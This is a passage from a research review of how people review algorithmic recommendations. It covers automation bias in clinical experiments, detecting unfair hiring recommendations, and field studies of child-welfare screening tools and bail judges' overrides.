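Those averages appear to cover all six cases. If the planted errors affected scores only on the three flawed cases, those scores fell by about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. The model is old, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

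Reviewers who agree with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same one in 57% of consultations. When physicians could not see the software's wrong diagnosis, they still gave the same one in 40% of consultations. The difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both people and software, so an experiment without an unaided group can make automation bias look larger than it is.

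Reviewers may also doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. At those rates, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review reduces total harm only when more than a quarter of recommendations are wrong.

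### Learning from patients' outcomes

Reviewers might do better if they could see how their cases turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

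In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Treatment works* | | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
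| Average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| *Treatment does nothing* | | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated more of the patients labeled sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. The useful comparison was between treated patients only, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment, the treatment was useless, but physicians could discover this only by leaving some patients untreated, and they treated most of the patients labeled sensitive.

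Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. This justifies the physicians' early treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels in their treatment decisions.

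### Many adjustments, little improvement

Reviewers who adjust recommendations instead of rubber-stamping them can make them worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and those from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that nearly matched the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

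Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates and 73% of the time when they could. Being able to adjust the estimates made people more willing to use the model, but it also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points, whereas quality control is supposed to reduce errors.

Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates. But they were slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate estimates, which were at least 26 points off, than the rest (60% against 64%), and they changed them by less when they did. A likely reason is that participants saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used. A misleading profile would therefore have misled both the model and the reviewer.

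The researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, differs slightly from the paper. According to the summary, participants were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than another person's. In the paper, they adjusted both equally often but changed the model's estimates by less.

### What many experiments show together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second gap was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as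 most reviewers do.

Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). One of the included papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

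A system that is usually right can help a great deal. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing AI advice. After seeing the advice, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected the advice, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Experiments with many planted errors measure how people respond to bad advice, so they cannot show whether a system helps overall.

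A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by the trade magazine Medical Economics, also found no advantage for physicians with AI over the better of the two alone. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, which they re-examined, a typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, and participants got no practice and weren't shown the correct answers afterwards.

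Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants saw explanations of the AI's advice but no correct answers, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they saw both explanations and correct answers, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got the answers, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The kind of feedback probably matters too. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw every outcome, but nobody told them whether the AI's labels were right.

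### Why do reviewers give way?

One possible reason reviewers miss wrong recommendations is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers test this by having some people commit to their own judgement before they see the recommendation, a method called cognitive forcing. If anchoring is the main problem, these people should catch more errors than those who see the recommendation first.

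In the heart-sound experiment, judging before seeing the recommendation did not improve performance overall. In the last block, participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it does not support the idea that it helps.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows how the benefit of judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment can disappear. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements, and a fictitious AI system gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right. After they saw it and could change their answers, only 43% were right, not significantly more than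 the 34% among people who saw the assessment first.

Few participants in either group adopted the wrong assessment. Of the 150 participants, 25 did, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Those 67 overrode the recommendation but did not reach the right verdict.

Other experiments found that order does matter. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who made their own judgment first were less likely to follow wrong advice about the ingredients of meals. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes physicians who deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion first. Anchoring may therefore be one reason people follow wrong advice, but it cannot explain why people abandon a correct answer they have already given.

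A high stated accuracy could explain that. Someone who hears that a system is right 96% of the time has a reason to doubt their own answer when it differs from the system's. A direct test would give everyone the same recommendations but tell randomly chosen groups different accuracy figures. Schlicker and colleagues gave all participants the same figure, so they could not isolate its effect. Vinas and colleagues gave no figure and still found that physicians followed the labels, so people can defer to a system without being told that it is highly accurate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling non-experts that the AI may err reduced the bias they picked up from it.

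Reviewers may also lose confidence in themselves. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first became less sure of their unaided answers over the four blocks, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system may have persuaded participants that they were the ones making mistakes, but note that this explanation needs further validation. An experiment could test it by telling some participants how accurate their own answers have been and checking whether they override wrong recommendations more often than the others.

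### Rare errors

Half of the recommendations in the heart-sound experiment were wrong, as were 30% of those in the main part of the mammogram experiment. Systems in regular use usually err much less often. Schlicker and colleagues point out that detecting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, which is especially hard when a system has worked flawlessly until then. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may stop looking closely and so catch a smaller share of errors than people do in a laboratory.

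These experiments do not show how large that effect is. Frequent errors could also lower the catch rate, if repeated disagreements reduce reviewers' confidence. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show different groups the same wrong recommendations and vary only the number of correct ones around them. For example, one group could see two correct recommendations for every wrong one, and another group could see 99.

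Such an experiment would be expensive. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a participant who reviews 40 cases has about a two-in-three chance of encountering no errors. A participant would need to review about 2,000 cases to encounter 20 errors, the number each participant encountered in the heart-sound experiment.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Some experiments may understate how well reviewers perform at work because they leave out information reviewers would normally have. The participants who classified heart sounds could not examine the patient or check vital signs, and those who predicted test scores had no facts beyond the model's. A reviewer's main advantage is often knowing a relevant fact that the system lacks, and these tasks removed that advantage. Berger and colleagues also cite the criticism that some experiments provide too little information for even a perfect reasoner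 to find the right answer.

Other omissions probably make reviewers look better. Participants had no queue of waiting patients, no interruptions and no manager who discouraged overrides. They also used the system for only one session, which was too short for their unaided skills to fade.

The stakes are also lower in experiments, where wrongly rejecting a recommendation harms nobody. A physician who wrongly rejects one may have to justify the decision to a patient or a court, which could make physicians examine a doubtful recommendation more carefully or make them reluctant to depart from it. Physicians at work can also order another test or ask a colleague, whereas most of these experiments required an immediate answer.

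## Do reviewers catch unfair recommendations?

A recruiter who suspects that a system is unfair to women can rarely find out by rereading one woman's application, because unfairness between groups is a pattern across many cases. Rejecting her may look reasonable and still be unfair if the system accepts men with the same qualifications. By contrast, a radiologist who misses a bleed may find it by looking at the same scan again.

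People have this difficulty even when no software is involved. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, point out that observers often have no other case to compare with the one they see. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. There may also be an explanation other than bias. A landlord who turns down a Muslim applicant may object to the applicant's religion, or may have found a tenant with better-documented finances.

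### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a system recommends approval for 50% of one group and 60% of another. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed from each group to detect the difference:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where none exists to 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real (the power). With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the result is

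7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2,

or 385 cases per group after rounding up. A gap of 20 points, between 50% and 70%, would take only about 90 per group, but a gap of five points would take about 1,560.

In practice, one group is often much smaller than the other. If the group with the 50% rate makes up a tenth of all cases, detecting the ten-point gap takes about 2,170 cases across both groups. An officer who handles 40 a day would need nearly 11 weeks and would have to record every person's group and recommendation, because memory is less reliable. In a sample of 20 cases from each group, the group with the lower approval rate would get at least as many approvals as the other about three times in ten. People overlook patterns even when they see the cases side by side, as most participants did with skewed training photographs.

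This kind of count, normally done in an audit, shows only that the rates differ. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what the groups' applications were like and on what fairness requires.

### Being able to tell, and being willing to object

Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to analyse how people detect unfair outputs. The theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss a problem. The reviewer may have low sensitivity, meaning they have trouble telling fair outputs from unfair ones, or a response bias that makes them want a lot of evidence before reporting a problem. Reviewers with this bias miss more unfair outputs but raise fewer false alarms.

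When the task is to spot wrong recommendations, a common measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means that the reviewer overrides wrong and correct recommendations equally often. In the experiment described earlier in which explanations made participants more inclined to agree with the AI, *d*′ was about 0.3 in one condition and 0.4 in the other, so the change was mostly in response bias.

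Telling reviewers to watch for discrimination may make them object more often to fair and unfair recommendations alike. To get better at telling the two apart, they need better evidence. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can monitor successfully only if they can detect the relevant cues. For group unfairness, many of those cues are in the files of people other than the one being assessed.

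Langer and colleagues add that reviewers have to choose a standard of fairness to detect unfairness. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a system recommends 90% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, so it recommends 54 men and 36 women. The system is fair if fairness means that qualified men and women have the same chance of being recommended, but not if it means that men and women overall do. The choice of standard therefore determines whether a reviewer who reports the system has caught a problem or raised a false alarm.

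Jakob and colleagues measured sensitivity and response bias directly in five studies of pay decisions, none of which involved AI. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a raise. They then saw employees' names, portraits and performance scores, along with a panel's decisions, and flagged the decisions they suspected were biased. They were more likely to suspect discrimination when a decision did harm, for example by denying a raise, or when it matched their idea of typical gender discrimination. Both factors mainly affected response bias, although harm also had a small effect on sensitivity.

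This suggests that reviewers may overlook unfair favours, which can do as much damage as unfair refusals when places are limited. The participants also knew from the rule what each employee deserved, which reviewers often don't know, so they could check a decision without comparing it with any other.

### Reviewers' own preferences

A reviewer's prejudices may also affect how they use advice. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' risk, with or without a risk score. The scores led participants to make higher predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. An audit of the scores alone would have missed the part of this inequality that came from how people responded to them.

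Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in the Netherlands. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, run shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to check childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Consistent with this, participants in the hiring experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet* who noticed the algorithm's bias rated it as less fair. But neither result shows that greater awareness would make reviewers correct a biased system.

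The European Commission's research centre ran a larger test with professionals in the summer of 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either done timed addition as a stand-in for work or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well or repaid more.

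Some professionals decided alone. Others had help from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers showed participants how much weight their AI gave to each characteristic, and told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

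Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Someone who resisted the generic AI on principle would look the same in these figures as someone who distrusted software. But if many had resisted it on principle, participants should have followed the fair AI more often than the generic one, and they did not.

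Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups, so the fair AI did not neutralise them and the generic AI did not strengthen them. Participants seem to have added their own preferences to whatever the AI advised. Under the strong form of selective adherence, biased advice would instead have the most influence on people who already agree with it.

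Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers suggest another reason why knowing about a bias may not be enough. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. Professionals can know that a system may discriminate without knowing that their employer wants them to correct for it.

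### When every recommendation looks reasonable

An unfair system can make recommendations that are each defensible on their own. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a 2025 University of Washington experiment that created this situation. In the experiment, 528 people in the US, recruited online, screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two white candidates and two Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. All were men, and their names and the clubs and societies they belonged to indicated their race.

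The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. In the moderate version, they set the bias to match how often three real language models preferred white candidates, or reversed that preference. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to pick three people, so choosing only qualified candidates meant favouring one group. Unbiased participants should favour white candidates about half the time. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

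| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. For high-status jobs, even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when there was no AI.

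Rereading a recommended candidate's résumé would not have exposed the bias, because that candidate was qualified. The participants had little chance to notice a pattern, since each saw only two biased scenarios and the researchers did not tell them the study was about race. A recruiter who used the system for weeks would have a better chance, because bias this strong would show up within a few dozen recommendations if someone kept count. The participants were also not professional recruiters, though many had some hiring experience.

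Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first increased how often participants selected candidates who went against racial stereotypes by about 13%. The overall effect of the order was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The experiment does not show how long such an effect would last.

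### When review narrows a gap

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, professional recruiters partly corrected the bias of a candidate recommendation system in their regular work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, the system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could assess the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. They usually contacted about 20 people. The paper measured fairness as a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, where 1 means equal chances.

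| Candidates selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top candidates, without review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the system's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' choices when they only searched | 0.81 |
| All choices when recruiters used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Reviewing the system's list removed about 30% of the gap. The list still influenced recruiters, because their choices from it were slightly less balanced than those of recruiters who skipped it. Using the list and then searching gave the best result, but recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult they expected the vacancy to be. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from the vacancies rather than from combining people with AI.

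The recruiters achieved this without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. The recruiters may instead not have noticed any unfairness. The system may have learned biases from a time when recruiters could see names and photographs. If so, recruiters who judged the same candidates on skills and experience would undo some of that bias by doing their normal job.

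A ratio below 1 does not by itself show that anyone treated women unfairly, because the main figures compare selected candidates with everyone in the database, where 81% of electricians are men. But when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, women were still under-represented in about 85% of them. Candidates also replied positively slightly more often when the selection for a vacancy was more balanced, so there was no sign that balance made the matches worse.

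Reviewers can also narrow a gap by correcting individual errors, if those errors fall mainly on one group. How well they correct an error may depend on its direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which answers were right, and the correct mark was either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

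When the mark teachers were shown was too low, their final marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark shown was too high, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent, but teachers rated its competence only after marking, so they may have been justifying the marks they had already given.

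The paper's "fairness gap" is the distance between one student's mark and the correct mark, so it does not compare groups. It can still help show how individual errors add up. Suppose an AI marks 30% of one group's scripts and 10% of another's three points too low, and marks the rest correctly. The groups lose an average of 0.9 and 0.3 points, a gap of 0.6. If teachers correct these errors as they did in the experiment and leave correct marks alone, the average losses fall to about 0.48 and 0.16, and the gap to 0.32. The teachers would nearly halve the gap without comparing the groups. Reviewers of Wilson and colleagues' résumés could not narrow the gap this way because there were no individual errors to correct.

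### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | What they knew about group membership | What counted as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | Gender and nationality, and whether the AI used them | Gender or nationality affecting choices between applicants |
| Wilson and colleagues | People recruited online | Race, from names and memberships | Favouring one race among similarly qualified candidates |
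| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters at work | Names, photographs and gender hidden | Women less likely than men to be selected |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | Not part of the experiment | A final mark far from the correct one |

In all four studies, people's decisions moved towards the advice. When reviewers only responded to recommendations, the result was usually between what the system advised and what people would have done without it. Review therefore tends to reduce unfairness when the reviewers are fairer than the system, as they were at Jobindex and as child-welfare staff may be when they override risk scores. Overrides can bring unfairness back if the system is fairer than its reviewers. The same people can be in both positions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were biased over both gender and nationality, and the generic AI reversed one bias while the fair AI failed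 to remove the other.

The studies differ most in how closely people followed the recommendations. Wilson and colleagues' participants nearly copied the AI, while the professionals in Italy and Germany followed it only loosely. One likely reason is that the candidates in Wilson's study were similarly qualified, so participants had little other basis for choosing and even a weak recommendation could decide the choice. The applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for choosing. The two groups of participants also differed in their professional experience, in whether choosing well earned them money, and in whether they knew about the bias.

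No study varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could do so by repeating the résumé experiment and telling a randomly chosen half of the participants which race the AI favours. If those participants still copied the AI, ignorance of the bias could not be the main explanation. Researchers could also tell another group about the bias and instruct them to correct for it, which would show whether reviewers mainly lack information or permission.

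## What happens when staff override recommendations at work?

Staff have information and face pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. Field studies of their overrides give mixed results. Child-welfare workers in one US county made up for many of a faulty tool's errors, while most bail judges in one US city did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

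Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of possible child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has summarised county records about each family in a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined predictions of whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would end up in care outside the home. If any child scored 18 or more on the second prediction, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could decline to investigate these reports only with a supervisor's approval.

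A technical fault made some database queries return zero regardless of the true value, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores about real children for research would be unethical, but here it happened by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups they can compare. The researchers recalculated the scores that workers should have seen, then checked whether workers treated right and wrong scores differently.

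Among reports with the same displayed score, the chance of investigation differed depending on whether the score was right, so workers were not simply following the tool.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

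Workers rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so more than half of the wrong labels still led to an investigation. Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports that should have had a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later findings supported these choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, but only 15% of the others.

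Workers could probably recognize faulty scores because they had access to the original records. The fault could make the tool treat a family's history as blank, but workers could still read that history in the county's database. They also knew what the caller had said. Many had made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool's launch would do as well.

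Workers may have compensated for wrong scores without recognising them as wrong. A worker who reads the file and gives the displayed score only modest weight will tend to agree with the correct score, because the correct score is based on the same file. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But workers might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the records.

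In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, which is not the same as being wrong about the child. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and some differences arose because the records changed later. The correct scores also had a weakness that staff could not have fixed by overriding individual scores. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (county human services department, 2024) explains that later versions of the tool stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

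### Race and the Allegheny tool

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that the workers reduced racial disparities. The county then told the researchers that their dataset had errors and sent a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

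| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Correcting the data did not change the main finding, but it reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also note that workers were not trying to predict the outcomes that the tool predicts.

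Another weakness of the comparison with the tool alone is that following the tool would have meant investigating more children of both races than workers did. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

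Most of the improvement came from reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Staff investigate most of these reports by default and need a supervisor's agreement to do otherwise, so making overrides harder appears to have reduced the disparity. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among the highest scores lasted. Other changes in the county could have contributed. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool.

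The two studies are compatible. Black children had high scores more often, so following the tool automatically would have produced a large racial gap in investigations. But before the tool, workers were more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same score. Having the score led them to treat reports with the same score more alike.

### Randomised trials in child protection

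*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; last revised February 2026) provides stronger evidence that staff can add to a score, from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, they could see a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families but not for the rest. The trial included 4,681 children. Teams were free to ignore the score, and their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

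Grimon and Mills measured harm by hospital visits, which are recorded whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, although not statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046).

The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by investigating more families or favouring those with high scores. When teams without the tool decided not to investigate a child who would have scored 20, that child's later harm was on average almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.1 when teams had the tool.

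The likely reason is that the score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let teams spend less effort searching old records and give more attention to the current situation.

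The trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups of children. In the 2026 version, Grimon and Mills attribute that significance to a problem with a software command, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

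Scores can also help when staff respond to them more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

Scores can have smaller effects in routine use. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western US where staff had the score at morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not at afternoon ones. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the difference was small and faded over time.

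### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Their overrides are easier to assess than most because a judge could not legally justify one by citing another goal.

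A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting it. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. For defendants the judge had jailed, they extrapolated from the cases of more lenient judges, much as the New York bail study did.

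Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode recommendations at similar rates to the others, for defendants with similar records. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

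The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which predict more. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, with no detectable effect on misconduct. The better judges were less prone to this.

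In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe these explanations as tentative because the study included only 62 judges. The explanations do fit the Colorado results, since extra facts help only people who can tell which ones matter.

### Hiring and sentencing

Managers who override hiring tests can also do harm. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced tests for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees, on average, than other managers with similar applicants. Their results should have been better if they had usually known something useful that the test missed, though the comparison does not show that every exception was a mistake.

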